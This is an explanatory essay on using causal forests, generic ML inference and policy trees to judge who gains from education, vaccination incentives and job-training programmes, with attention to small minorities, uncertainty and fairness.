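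Distillation means training a simple model to imitate a complicated one. The analyst fits the forest, records its estimate for every person, and grows one tree to predict those estimates instead of working from raw incomes. Researchers do not fully understand why this works better than growing a tree on the original data, but the forest has already averaged out much of the noise. In his thesis, Rehill develops the method for causal forests and applies it to a conditional cash-transfer scheme in Morocco.

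A distilled tree is probably the most useful of these tools for an official who wants an overall picture that someone else can check. But it also reproduces the forest's mistakes. And a tree with few final groups tends to leave out small minorities, for the same reason that they score zero on importance.

### A linear summary

Economists are used to reading regressions, so the standard software also offers a "best linear projection". It begins with a score for each person, which for a yes-or-no treatment such as a degree is

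Γᵢ = m₁(Xᵢ) − m₀(Xᵢ) + Wᵢ × (Yᵢ − m₁(Xᵢ)) / e(Xᵢ) − (1 − Wᵢ) × (Yᵢ − m₀(Xᵢ)) / (1 − e(Xᵢ))

m₁ and m₀ are the predicted incomes with and without the degree, and e is the predicted chance of having one. Suppose a graduate had a 50% chance of getting a degree, with a predicted income of $70,000 with it and $50,000 without it, and actually earns $74,000. Her score is $20,000 + $4,000 / 0.5 = $28,000. One person's score is extremely noisy, but averages of many scores are reliable if at least one of the nuisance models is right, a property called double robustness. The software then fits a straight-line relationship between the scores and a few chosen characteristics.

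| Characteristic | Change in the return to one more year (preprint) | Change in the return to a degree (published article) |
|---|---|---|
| Female | −$2,954* | Not included |
| Born ten years later | −$475* | −$2,038* |
| Father's job ten points higher in status, out of 100 | +$393* | +$122 |

(An asterisk marks significance at the 5% level. The figures for birth and status convert the papers' coefficients to these units.)

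The preprint estimates a large gap between women's and men's returns to education. If women made up half the sample and were otherwise like the men, their return would be about $4,300 a year and the men's about $7,200. Rehill and Biddle suggest that the general pay gap and the effect of motherhood on wages may explain the difference. Those two explanations would call for different policies, and the regression does not distinguish them.

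The published regression leaves out sex because Rehill and Biddle chose from the forest's more important variables, and sex had fallen to nineteenth out of 33. Yet the SHAP chart in the same article indicates that men gain more from a degree than women do. An official who read only the regression would miss this gap. An analyst who selects variables by importance will also always drop Indigenous origin, because its importance is zero, and readers of the regression will not know that anything is missing. Officials need the summary to include sensitive attributes, whatever their importance scores, to judge whether a policy is just.

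A more direct check is to average the scores over the members of a group and report a margin of error. This average does not depend on whether the trees split on the group, but it may be very imprecise. If the scores vary as much within a group that makes up 3% of the sample as they do in the whole sample, the group's standard error is about 5.8 times the overall one. The margin would be about ±$3,600 for an extra year of education and ±$23,000 for a degree, which is more than the degree's average effect. That result would still be much more useful to an official than a zero, because it would show that HILDA is too small to determine whether the group benefits from a degree.

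A linear summary can also miss large groups. The preprint's SHAP chart indicated that middle-aged people gained most from education. If returns were $2,000 for the young, $8,000 for the middle-aged and $2,000 for the old, the best straight line would be flat. In three simulations by Patinier and colleagues, linear summaries reproduced 45%, 11% and 3% of the variation in the forest's estimates, and on two real datasets, 31% and 81%. Readers therefore cannot tell from the regression table alone whether a linear summary is nearly adequate or nearly worthless.

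### Controls that education itself changed

The preprint used 34 of the 6,993 possible variables in HILDA. Rehill and Biddle rejected most of the others because the survey measures them years after people left education, when education may already have changed them. Economists call such variables bad controls.

Adjusting for current occupation, for example, removes any gain that comes from getting into a better-paid line of work, as it did with the training course. The remaining comparison may also be biased, because someone who became an engineering manager without a degree is probably unusually able. Readers couldn't see either problem in a list of 50,000 trees, and an automated search through 6,993 variables would include occupation because it is a strong predictor of income.

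Rehill and Biddle argue that variable importance helps here, because a bad control can do serious damage only if the trees split on it, in which case it should rank high in the table. This is partly right, but the published table ranks variables only in the forest that estimates how effects vary. A bad control can also distort the two nuisance models, which have their own trees, so an analyst would need to check importance in all three models.

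Even a careful selection can include doubtful variables. One of the 34 variables is the age at which people first left home, and many young people leave home to go to university. The preprint also used a variable labelled "State", presumably the state where the person now lives, which could depend on where a graduate found work. The published article drops this variable. Both variables had low importance, so they probably did little harm.

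Some variables are unsuitable as controls but could still help describe who gains. The number of children a woman has is one of them, because motherhood lowers many women's earnings after they finish their education. An analyst can leave children out of the nuisance models and put them into the forest that looks for varying effects. The standard package allows this, but the software that Rehill and Biddle needed for SHAP does not, so they left children out altogether. Their choice of explanation tool therefore limited what the model could reveal about women. (Including children would bring its own difficulty, since education also affects how many children people have, and graduates with two children may not be comparable to non-graduates with two.)

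### What the placebo tests can detect

Officials need to know whether the nuisance models have worked, though they do not need to understand how. Rehill and Biddle checked this with two tests. In one they randomly shuffled education among the people in the sample, and in the other they shuffled income. Either shuffle removes the connection between education and income, so the true effect is zero and an estimate far from zero suggests a fault in the method.

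| Test | Preprint: average effect (standard error) | Published article: average effect (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Education shuffled | $9 ($256) | $2,971 ($2,185) |
| Income shuffled | −$716 ($535) | $413 ($1,792) |

None of the four estimates differs significantly from zero. The preprint's $9 is reassuring because its margin of error rules out a false average effect of more than about $500. The published $2,971 is less reassuring because its margin runs from about −$1,300 to $7,300, and the upper end is more than a third of the estimated return to a degree.

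An average near zero can also conceal errors that cancel out. If the method wrongly estimated +$3,000 for men and −$3,000 for women, the average would be zero and an official would see a gender gap that did not exist. Rehill and Biddle therefore plotted the placebo estimates against people's real education and income. With shuffled incomes, the estimates still varied with real education, which should not happen. Rehill and Biddle attribute this to the nuisance model for education in the preprint, but to the one for income in the published article, where they add that double robustness may have protected the real estimates. The change in explanation shows how hard these tests are to interpret, even for the people who built the forest.

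The test's most important limitation is that shuffling cannot reveal a confounder missing from the data. Suppose able people stay in education longer and would earn more anyway, and HILDA has no measure of ability. The estimate from the real data would then be too high. But shuffling education removes its link with ability, so the placebo estimate would be close to zero and the model would pass the test despite the error.

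Rehill and Biddle also checked overlap in the published analysis and found that many people had such a low estimated chance of getting a degree that the data contained no comparable graduates. A low estimated chance can make a graduate's score in the linear summary extreme. If the graduate in the earlier example had had only a 5% chance of a degree, the same $4,000 surprise in her income would have raised her score to $100,000. Rehill and Biddle suggest removing such cases, at least to see whether the results change. The average would then leave out the people least likely to get a degree, and a minister who wants to widen access to university may care about them most.

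### How other researchers report their forests

Only a minority of papers that use the causal forest have published overlap checks, according to Rehill and Biddle. *How do applied researchers use the Causal Forest?*, Rehill's review of 133 peer-reviewed papers, found several common ways of presenting the results. One is to chart the estimated effects against one characteristic at a time, which can show a curve that a straight line would miss. Such a chart does not separate that characteristic from related ones. If younger Australians have better-educated parents, for example, a chart by age partly shows the influence of parents. A histogram of the individual estimates would be more likely to mislead, because the estimates vary even when the true effects are equal, as they did in the simulated American school data.

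Researchers generally relied on recorded characteristics to remove confounding, though some of the papers analysed randomised experiments, which need fewer checks. According to the review, researchers largely follow examples from the standard software's developers, so its default outputs have strongly influenced what readers see. In his thesis, Rehill describes many of the ways of drawing conclusions from forests as basic or statistically unsound.

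### What newer methods fix

Patinier and colleagues designed their method, CausalTreeHFD, specifically for causal forests. It first changes the forest so that each tree produces its own effect estimate and the forest averages them. The two-tree forest described earlier would then give $5,500 instead of $4,000. The researchers remove very small leaves to keep the trees' estimates stable, and they prove that the new forest also approaches the true effects as the amount of data grows.

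The method then divides the estimates into parts:

τ(x) = constant + Σ (part due to each characteristic) + Σ (part due to each pair)

The part for a pair, such as age and sex, contains only what neither characteristic can explain alone. This rule makes the division unique, even when characteristics are correlated. An analyst can plot each part as a curve and report how much of the variation in effects it accounts for.

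In the same three simulations, the division reproduced 96% to 99% of the variation in the standard forest's estimates. It recovered the separate parts somewhat more accurately than SHAP applied to the new forest when the characteristics were correlated, but was no better when they were independent. In the hardest simulation, it captured 40% of the variation in the true joint effect of two characteristics, compared with 35% for SHAP.

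Patinier and colleagues also applied it to an American survey experiment that asked some people whether the country spends too much on "welfare" and others whether it spends too much on "assistance to the poor". The second wording cut the share answering "too much" from 48% to 11%. Political views accounted for 52% of the variation in this effect, party identification for 23% and years of education for 7%. The usual count of splits also ranked political views and party identification highest, but it understated the importance of political views and overstated that of characteristics that hardly mattered.

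The method therefore deals with several of the Australian tools' faults. It explains a forest whose trees do add up, it shows curves as well as straight lines, and it doesn't penalise yes-or-no characteristics for having only one place to split. It does not solve the problem of small groups, because a characteristic's share of the variation still depends on how many people have it. If returns to a year of education have a standard deviation of $3,000, a gap of $2,000 between two equal halves of the population accounts for 11% of the variation, while the same gap between a 3% minority and everyone else accounts for 1.3%.

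An explanation can be faithful to the forest even when the forest is wrong. In one simulation, the division matched 96% of the variation in the forest's estimates, but the forest had captured only 40% of the variation in the true effects. Patinier and colleagues acknowledge that their method reproduces the forest's errors, needs large samples and gives no margin of error, so small datasets may produce false discoveries. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) addresses statistical uncertainty in measures of variable importance.

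Other weaknesses come from choices made before anyone tries to explain the model. *Honesty in Causal Forests* found that using separate data to choose the splits and estimate the effects, the default in many packages, can make individual estimates less accurate when effects vary a lot and the dataset is large enough to detect that variation. An official could not tell from a chart of the results that a default setting had made them less accurate. No explanation of a finished forest can reveal a missing confounder either.

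Rehill and Biddle recommend using causal machine learning only where it adds something a simpler method cannot, for example when evaluators have little idea in advance who will benefit. If a minister has a specific question, such as whether women gain as much from a degree as men, an analyst can answer it with one regression that compares the two groups. Critics can read that regression in full, although they would still have to ask whether it had removed the confounding.

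## Vaccination incentives in India: how much subgroup evidence the data can bear

The government of Haryana, in northern India, had found a way to get more children vaccinated, but the method was expensive and nobody had a strong theory about which villages would respond. Rehill and Biddle recommend causal machine learning for this kind of problem. In *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2025) used data from 103 villages to investigate where the method would work.

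### The experiment in Haryana

About 90% of parents in the study area thought vaccination was beneficial, and almost all had taken their older children for polio drops. But the full course of vaccines takes about a year, and only 19% of the older children had received the last one, against measles, by 15 months.

In 2017 the state government and a team led by the economist Esther Duflo tested three ways to bring families back: phone credit for attending, text-message reminders, and local "ambassadors" who told people about vaccination camps. They combined variants of the three in 75 ways and assigned the combinations to villages at random. An earlier analysis found that combining reminders with ambassadors known for passing on news cost the least per vaccinated child. Adding phone credit that rose with each visit produced the most vaccinations but cost more per child. The government therefore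 wanted to use this package only where it worked best.

Chernozhukov and colleagues compared 25 villages that received the full package with 78 that received none of its parts. Over 12 months, an average of 10.1 children a month received the measles vaccine in each village with the package, 38% more than the 7.3 in each comparison village. The researchers also had data on 36 characteristics of each village from before the experiment, including religion, caste, education and past vaccination.

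### Splitting the data 250 times

A search through 36 characteristics of 103 villages would turn up large differences by chance. The researchers therefore trained a model on a random two thirds of the data to predict the package's effect from a village's characteristics. They used the remaining third to measure the effect where the model had predicted large or small gains. This measurement is valid even if the model is inaccurate. If its predictions are worthless, the groups it picks out will show no systematic difference.

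A single split depends on luck, however. Imai and Li (2025), in *Comment on "Generic machine learning inference on heterogeneous treatment effects in randomized experiments"*, note that researchers can reach different conclusions depending on the random seed, the number that determines how the computer divides the data. Chernozhukov and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 250 times and reported medians:

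estimate = median of the 250 estimates

interval = median of the 250 lower limits to median of the 250 upper limits

This protects against a lucky split, but it can make the intervals wider than necessary. In Imai and Li's simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time contained it almost 100% of the time. Wider intervals make a real disadvantage in a small group harder to detect.

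### Three results

The method first tests whether effects vary at all, by fitting a line through the measured effects:

effect ≈ β₁ + β₂ × (predicted effect − average predicted effect)

β₁ is the average effect. β₂ is 1 if the predictions are well calibrated, and 0 if effects do not vary or the model cannot predict how they vary. A β₂ clearly above zero therefore shows that effects differ between villages, but a β₂ near zero would not show that every village gains equally.

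Chernozhukov and colleagues tried four machine-learning methods. The elastic net, a regression that shrinks or drops weak predictors, and a neural network did best, and the random forest did worst. The estimate of β₂ was 1.05 with the elastic net (95% interval 0.83 to 1.26) and 0.90 with the neural network (0.69 to 1.11), which is strong evidence of variation.

The next step is to rank villages by predicted effect, divide them into fifths, and estimate the average effect in each fifth. The table gives measles vaccinations per village per month, with 95% intervals.

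| | Elastic net | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect, all villages | +2.8 (1.1 to 4.5) | +2.4 (0.8 to 4.0) |
| Effect in the most affected fifth | +13.2 (8.2 to 18.7) | +11.2 (7.7 to 14.5) |
| Effect in the least affected fifth | −8.0 (−13.4 to −2.6) | −6.6 (−10.4 to −2.8) |
| Difference between these fifths | 21.6 (13.7 to 29.7) | 18.1 (12.8 to 23.5) |
| Level without the package, most affected fifth | 2.4 | 1.1 |
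| Level without the package, least affected fifth | 12.6 | 9.6 |

Although vaccinations rose on average, the package seems to have discouraged parents in one group of villages from vaccinating their children. Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest that small payments and mild social pressure may have displaced some parents' own motivation to vaccinate.

These effects are large enough to call for some caution. The package raised monthly vaccinations from 2.4 to 15.7 in the most affected fifth and cut them from 12.6 to 4.6 in the least affected fifth, according to the elastic net estimates, reversing which group had more. Sample splitting guards against such a pattern arising by chance only if all of a village's months fall on the same side of each split. Otherwise a model could learn a village's record and then appear to predict it. A second experiment in new villages would be a better test than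 any further analysis of these 103.

Finally, the method compares the characteristics of the most and least affected fifths of villages. In the most affected fifth, identified using the elastic net, 13% of older children had received the measles vaccine by 15 months, compared with 24% in the least affected fifth. The neural network gave almost the same figures. The government already wanted to favour villages with low vaccination, so in Haryana, unlike in the Kenyan study, helping those furthest behind did not conflict with achieving the largest gain.

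The results for sensitive attributes are less settled. According to the elastic net, the most affected villages were 17% Muslim on average and the least affected 2%. According to the neural network, the shares were 3% and 2%. An official who wanted to know whether the package suited villages with many Muslims would get a different answer from each model, though both fit the data well. By chance, the lottery also gave the package to villages with more Muslims (11% on average, against 3% in the comparison villages), which left few similar villages to compare them with. The methods agreed that households from castes India does not officially class as disadvantaged were about half as common in the most affected villages, although caste was also unknown for more households there.

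These results don't give the government a list of villages, because each of the 250 splits trains a new model that can rank the villages differently. The government could choose villages by low past vaccination alone, but the effect there could be considerably smaller than 13.2, which is the effect in villages that the models selected using all 36 characteristics.

### What the package cost

The researchers also estimated how many vaccinations each dollar bought, counting nurses' salaries and other fixed costs as well as vaccines, phone credit and the cost of recruiting ambassadors. These are the elastic net's results, converted to vaccinations per $1,000:

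| Villages, by predicted effect | With the package | Without it | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least affected fifth | 33 | 47 | −13 (−17 to −9) |
| Second fifth | 32 | 44 | −12 (−17 to −7) |
| Third fifth | 37 | 43 | −6 (−11 to −2) |
| Fourth fifth | 39 | 39 | 0 (−5 to 4) |
| Most affected fifth | 36 | 35 | +2 (−4 to 7) |

In the top two fifths, the package led to enough extra vaccinations that the lower fixed cost per vaccination roughly offset the cost of the package. Chernozhukov and colleagues conclude that it can be as cost-effective there as the existing service. That conclusion is a little strong for the most affected fifth, where the interval runs from about 11% fewer vaccinations per dollar to 20% more.

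A minister who wants the most vaccinations per dollar has no clear reason to use the package anywhere, but there is a good reason to use it in the top two fifths if the goal is to reach villages with very low vaccination rates. Vaccinating each extra child there probably costs about as much as vaccinating a child the service already reaches.

### Why small groups need very large samples

A fifth of 103 villages is about 21, and only about five of those would have received the package. To see how quickly precision falls as groups shrink, suppose N people take part in an experiment, half of them receive the treatment, and the outcome has a standard deviation of σ. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

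for the average effect: 2σ / √N

for the effect on a group that makes up a share p of the sample: 2σ / √(pN)

for the difference between that group's effect and everyone else's: (2σ / √N) × 1 / √(p(1 − p))

With two equal groups, p is 0.5 and the last factor is 2, so the error of the difference is twice that of the average effect. If the difference is also half as large as the average effect, its error must fall to a quarter for the experiment to detect it as reliably as the average effect. Because the error shrinks only with the square root of N, that takes 16 times as many people. The statistician Andrew Gelman popularised this figure in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018).

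For smaller groups the numbers get much worse. The last column below assumes an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect.

| Group's share of the sample | Error of the difference, relative to the average effect's | Sample needed to detect a difference half as large as the average effect | Chance of detecting that difference without a larger sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 16 times | 11% |
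| 20% | 2.5 times | 25 times | 9% |
| 10% | 3.3 times | 44 times | 7% |
| 5% | 4.6 times | 84 times | 6% |
| 1% | 10 times | 404 times | 5% |

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of giving a significant result when there is no difference. For a group that makes up 5% of the sample, a real difference of this size raises that chance by only about one percentage point. Significant results from such tests also exaggerate the true difference, because even with two groups of equal size, an estimate has to be at least 2.8 times the true difference to reach significance.

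Suppose a trial includes 10,000 children, half of the families receive reminders, and about half of all the children get vaccinated. The standard error of the average effect is then about 1 percentage point. If the reminders raise vaccination by 6 points, the trial will almost certainly detect it. For a minority of 500 children, the standard error is 4.5 points and the margin of error is about ±9 points. If the reminders did nothing for these children, perhaps because they were in the wrong language, the estimate could easily be +6 points. To measure the effect on the minority as precisely as the average effect, the trial would need 10,000 minority children, or 200,000 children in all if it recruited each group in proportion to its size.

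The practical remedy is to recruit more of the minority than its share of the population and correct for this when calculating the overall average, which evaluators can do only if they decide which groups matter before the study begins. Chernozhukov and colleagues also advise researchers to name any important group in advance, because splitting the sample to search for unknown groups reduces precision. In an example from an earlier version of their article, it reduced precision about as much as discarding half the data.

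The lottery in Haryana assigned whole villages, which further weakens the evidence about subgroups. Children in one village share a nurse, camp and ambassador, so a thousand more children from the same 103 villages would add much less information than a thousand from new villages.

### What a margin of error leaves out

Sampling error is only one reason to doubt an estimate, and an official who asks for more data in response to every doubt will often be disappointed:

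| Source of uncertainty | Does the usual interval include it? | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Yes | More people from the group in question |
| Errors in the nuisance models | Only if the models are accurate enough | Randomisation, or excluding people with no real comparison group |
| Choice of method | No | Reporting the results of several methods |
| Doubtful assumptions | No | A better design, or bounds that need fewer assumptions |

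In a lottery the chance of treatment is known. Otherwise a nuisance model has to predict it, and errors in that model can badly distort the estimated effects. Knaus (2020), in *Double Machine Learning Based Program Evaluation under Unconfoundedness*, estimated the effects of four kinds of course on Swiss jobseekers' employment over 31 months. The average effects were mostly in line with earlier research, but some individual estimates lay outside the range of possible effects.

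Knaus's method builds on the same kind of score as the linear summary of the Australian forest. A low estimated chance of treatment can make a person's score extreme. These extreme scores largely cancel out in an average over thousands of people, but they may not in an estimate for one kind of person. The risk is greatest for people whom caseworkers rarely send on a course, who may be the people an official suspects are being overlooked.

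Doubts about assumptions can remain even in a randomised experiment. If some parents in Haryana took their children to a neighbouring village to collect the phone credit, part of the measured gain in vaccinations would be offset by a loss in their home villages. The study's uncertainty intervals would not account for that error.

Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest that when two methods perform about equally well, researchers should report a range that covers both intervals. For the most affected fifth of villages, that range is 7.7 to 18.7 extra vaccinations a month. Readers who instead pick the method whose result they prefer should treat its 95% interval as a 90% interval.

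### Where causal trees are least accurate

Some methods are also much less reliable for some people than for others. In *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects*, Matias Cattaneo, Jason Klusowski and Ruiqi Yu study single causal trees in an ideal setting, a randomised experiment in which the treatment has the same effect on everyone. Since there are no real differences to find, a tree splits the data where chance makes the effects look most different. This is often near the edge of the data, where a handful of people can have an unusual average by luck. The tree then uses that handful to estimate the effect on anyone with those characteristics.

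They prove that a tree's largest error for any kind of person can therefore shrink more slowly than any power of the sample size. The average error over the whole population can still be small. Honest splitting of the data barely helps, because it doesn't prevent the tiny groups.

In simulations with 1,000 people, the errors were smallest for people whose characteristics were near the middle of the range. They grew towards the extremes and in deeper trees. The same happened when the researchers used the characteristics of participants in an American job-training experiment. An official who saw only a model's average accuracy would not know that its estimates for the very young, the very old or the very poor might be much worse.

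This proof does not cover causal forests whose trees must put a minimum share of people on each side of every split, and existing guarantees for forests assume a rule of that kind. If that minimum is a fifth, a tree needs at least three splits to reach a group that makes up 1% of the people. Without such a rule, a tree can isolate a small group in fewer splits, but it can also split off people who appear different only because of noise.

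### Many analyses of one dataset

Analysts make other decisions besides choosing a model. In 2026, several studies used AI agents, language models that plan and carry out an analysis on their own, to see how much those decisions matter. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) used a dataset that 29 teams of human researchers had already analysed to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. 76% of the human analyses and 86% of the agents' analyses concluded that they do. The agents' conclusions clustered around a moderate yes and a weak no, while the humans' conclusions were more evenly spread.

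*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that results can differ even when the same language model runs the same task with identical settings. Results also depend on the analyst's assumptions. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes work by Bertran and co-authors in which AI agents' conclusions varied about as much as those of human teams. Changing the language model or the persona in its instructions shifted the conclusions, even among analyses that passed a check of their methods.

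These agents mostly tested a single hypothesis. Searching for subgroups involves more decisions, so the results would probably vary more. A ministry could now commission a hundred sound analyses of a reform's effect on a minority and publish the most convenient one. It could also publish all hundred, which would show how much the conclusion depends on the analyst. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes both possibilities.

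### Ranges and decisions

The economist Charles Manski has long criticised what he calls "incredible certitude", the practice of reporting exact figures that the data and assumptions can't support. In *Communicating uncertainty in policy analysis* (2019), he writes that exact predictions of policy outcomes are routine and expressions of uncertainty are rare. He wants analysts to report the range of effects that credible assumptions allow, as with the bounds on the share of people a programme harms. He argues that false certainty leads planners to choose policies that would be best only if untenable assumptions held, and that it hides the value of further research.

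In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski concludes that reporting single figures has some appeal in limited contexts at most. The usual objection to reporting a range instead is that officials can't act on it. Manski considers the reasons economists give for single figures, including the belief that the public cannot or will not cope with uncertainty.

People often act without an exact prediction, as when they insure their houses, and Northwestern University (2026) reports that Manski now recommends treating climate policy in a similar way. Officials can do the same if they have a rule for choosing. Suppose the trial of reminders gives an estimate of +3 points for the minority, with a range from −6 to 12. An official who acts only on statistically significant effects would not extend the reminders to this group. An official who wants to keep the worst possible mistake small would extend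 them, because extending them could lower vaccination by up to 6 points, while withholding them could forgo a gain of up to 12. Neither official could judge how large the mistake might be from the +3 estimate alone.

The objection still has some force, because a range does not settle a decision by itself, and a minister could use a wide one to justify almost anything. But an official who waits for statistical significance will usually pass over small groups, even when a policy helps them. If the minority in this trial gained the same 6 points as everyone else, the trial would find a statistically significant effect for the minority only about 27% of the time. Where the range includes both benefit and harm, the official could extend the reminders to half of the minority's villages, chosen by lottery, to test whether they help.

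## Assigning jobseekers in Flanders and Switzerland: when the model starts to decide

An employment office decides thousands of times a year who goes on which course. Policy learning can automate that step too, by using estimated effects to compute a rule for who receives which treatment. If an office follows the rule, the model has direct power, meaning that its output determines the decision. Studies of unemployed people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium, and in Switzerland show what such rules would do.

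### From estimated effects to a rule

The computer starts from Γᵢ(d), the estimated outcome for people like person i in programme d, such as the number of months they would work after a vocational course. A rule π takes a person's recorded characteristics zᵢ and returns a programme. Its value is the average outcome it would produce:

V(π) = average of Γᵢ(π(zᵢ))

The computer searches for the rule with the highest value, but someone must first decide which outcome Γ measures, which characteristics z the rule may use and how many places each programme has. The rule can use fewer characteristics than the model that estimates the effects. For example, an analyst can include nationality in the model but leave it out of z.

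If places are unlimited, the best rule sends each person to the programme with the highest estimate for them, but if places are limited, each assignment also depends on everyone else's estimates. Suppose there is one place on a vocational course and one on an orientation course, which helps people choose an occupation. Anna would gain five months of work from the vocational course and four from the orientation course. Bram would gain four and one. If Anna takes the vocational place and Bram the orientation place, they gain 5 + 1 = 6 months in total. If they swap, they gain 4 + 4 = 8. The rule therefore gives Bram the vocational place, although Anna would gain more from it. She could reasonably object even if every estimate were correct.

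A rule that compares thousands of individual estimates is a black box to the caseworkers who have to apply it. The usual alternative is a policy tree, a small decision tree that assigns one programme to each final group. A tree with three levels of yes-or-no questions has at most eight groups. The software compares whole trees instead of choosing one question at a time, so it finds the best tree of that size.

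A policy tree, unlike a causal tree, splits people only where a different programme becomes the better choice. If a course adds six months of work for recent migrants and one month for everyone else, but is the best option for both groups, an unrestricted policy tree need not separate them. An official who saw only the tree would not learn that the course does much less for most people.

### Reassigning jobseekers in Flanders

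*Priority to unemployed immigrants?* (Cockx, Lechner and Bollens, 2023) applied this approach to training in Flanders. Joost Bollens works for the Flemish employment service, which supplied the data. The study used the same modified causal forest as the Canadian evaluators and covered about 60,000 people aged 21 to 55 who claimed unemployment benefits after losing a job between December 2014 and June 2016. Most had not joined any programme in their first nine months without work. The table compares them with people who had, using figures from the working-paper version (Cockx, Lechner and Bollens, 2020).

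| Programme | Participants | Average length | Average effect on months in work, over 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short vocational training | 1,305 | 3.8 months | +3.4 |
| Long vocational training | 1,220 | 7.2 months | +1.0 |
| Orientation training | 1,115 | 1.1 months | −1.4 |

All three programmes initially kept people out of work, because participants spent less time looking for jobs. Economists call this the lock-in effect. Orientation training later improved people's chances, but not enough to make up for the lost time within 30 months.

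The effects were larger for recent migrants who spoke little Dutch, partly because someone unlikely to find a job soon loses little by attending a course. But migrants also gained more after the courses ended.

The researchers then simulated a different allocation. In the published article, black-box rules that kept to the existing number of places on average added more than a month of employment within 30 months. A shallow policy tree achieved about 85% of this gain. (The 2020 version put the share at about 70%.)

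The 2020 version describes a tree with three levels. Most of its employment gains came from two changes. People over 28 born in an eastern EU country would go to vocational training, taking the long course if they had worked in Belgium for more than nine months and the short course otherwise. People from other countries who spoke poor Dutch would go to orientation training.

The article's title describes this as priority for immigrants, but for many of them it would mean a place in the programme with the worst average result. The rule may send them there because the model estimates that orientation training helps this group. If the rule has to fill every existing place, however, it may also send them there because they would lose less than others. An official would need the estimated effect for this group to know which reason applies, because the tree gives only the assignment.

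The tree also could not assign these migrants to a Dutch course. Cockx and colleagues left language training out because almost everyone who took it was a foreigner with limited Dutch, so there were too few similar people to compare them with. They excluded intensive counselling because a placebo test suggested that participants differed from non-participants in ways the data did not capture. Only about a fifth of programme participants had joined one of the three programmes in the model. A caseworker could still suggest a language course, unless the office relied on the tree alone.

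The individual estimates behind the rules are also fragile. In very rare cases, a single former trainee accounted for up to 25% of the weight in an estimate, and Cockx and colleagues acknowledge that reliable individual estimates need much larger samples. They also checked whether the training appeared to affect people's previous spell of unemployment, which it could not have done. For long vocational training, this false effect was half a month of work, with a standard error of 0.3 months. It could be due to chance, but the programme's estimated real effect was only one month.

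Belgium's rules have changed since then. Until October 2016, a person could qualify for benefits largely through work abroad, after as little as one day of work in Belgium, so the recent migrants in the data may differ from those who qualify now. Benefits also had no time limit until January 2026, when Belgium capped them at two years, as Belga News Agency reported in *Fewer unemployed to end up on social assistance than feared, study finds* (2026). Jobseekers who face a cap may look for work sooner, which would change what they gain or lose from a course. An official who reads an old evaluation can allow for such changes, but an assignment rule stays the same until someone updates it.

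### Equal assignment in Switzerland

Cockx and colleagues warned that using country of birth and knowledge of Dutch might not be legally or politically acceptable, and suggested that a government could build legal or political restrictions into the search for an assignment rule. Lechner and three co-authors later did something similar with Swiss data in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*. They wanted assignments that did not depend on a person's sex or nationality, because the Swiss authorities explicitly promote equal opportunities on both grounds.

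The Swiss study used records of 64,262 people who were unemployed in German-speaking Switzerland in 2003. Its policy trees could use age, past earnings and whether a person had a degree. All three can act as proxies for sex and nationality, so leaving out sex and nationality would not have been enough to keep them from influencing the assignments.

The researchers therefore replaced each person's earnings with a rank within that person's own group:

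rank = share of people of the same sex and nationality who earned no more

They did the same for age and degree, then let the computer build a tree from the ranks. Suppose the tree assigns everyone below the 40th percentile of earnings to a vocational course and everyone else to a computer course. Then 40% of each group is assigned to the vocational course.

Caseworkers cannot easily use a rule written in percentiles, so the final step converts each threshold back into francs, separately for each group. If the 40th percentile is 50,000 francs for Swiss men and 25,000 for foreign women, a Swiss man who earned 30,000 goes to the vocational course and a foreign woman who earned 30,000 goes to the computer course. Caseworkers have to know a client's sex and nationality to apply the rule, although its purpose is to make assignments independent of both.

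Degrees are harder to handle because people either have one or do not, so many people have the same value. To keep the shares equal, the rule may have to split these people at random, which could put two people with identical records on different courses.

The adjustment also treats each characteristic separately, so combinations of characteristics can still differ between groups. If older foreign women usually had low earnings and older Swiss men high earnings, a rule that combined age and earnings could still separate the two groups.

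The table shows the model's estimates for several rules. The last column gives Cramér's V, which measures how strongly sex and nationality are associated with the assigned programme, from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

| Rule | Average months in work, out of 31 | Association with sex and nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' actual assignments | 14.528 | 0.065 |
| Black box: highest estimate for each person | 18.174 | 0.097 |
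| Tree that uses sex and nationality | 17.909 | 0.459 |
| Tree that leaves them out | 17.882 | 0.266 |
| Tree with the fairness adjustment | 17.882 | 0.077 |
| Computer course for everyone | 17.873 | 0 |

The adjusted tree yields 0.027 fewer months of work per person than the tree that uses sex and nationality, a loss of less than a day over two and a half years. The researchers conclude that fairness required little sacrifice in this application. But the tree that uses sex and nationality is only 0.036 months better than sending everyone on a computer course, and the adjustment gives up three quarters of that advantage. The loss was small because assigning people to different programmes added little work in the first place. In Flanders, where the gain from doing so was larger and came mainly from birthplace and language, a similar fairness requirement would probably reduce employment much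 more.

The caseworkers' low figure is not a fair measure of their judgement, because three quarters of their clients received no programme, whereas every simulated rule assigns everyone to a course and ignores limits on places. Only 1.4% of these jobseekers had taken a computer course, and the adjusted tree would send 81% of them on one. Computer skills were in demand in 2003, but they would have been a smaller advantage if most other applicants had acquired them too.

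By the study's own measure, the caseworkers' assignments were also slightly less associated with sex and nationality than those of the adjusted tree, for which a statistical test still rejected independence. When the researchers counted only work in the second year or in the final 12 months, the association fell almost to zero. However, the adjustment then reduced employment slightly more, and more people went to vocational courses, which seem to keep people out of work for longer at first. The choice of period therefore affects who gets which course, and it reflects a value judgement about how long a jobseeker should wait for a better result.

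The average loss is small, but some people's outcomes change more. Compared with the tree that leaves out sex and nationality, the adjusted tree lowers the estimated outcome for groups containing 4.9% of people and raises it for groups containing 5.0%. The hardest-hit group loses about 2.2 months of work on average. Both those who lose and those who gain tend to be older and to have had low earnings, so the adjustment mostly shifts opportunities among people who were already in a weak position.

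### Who gets which treatment and who ends up how

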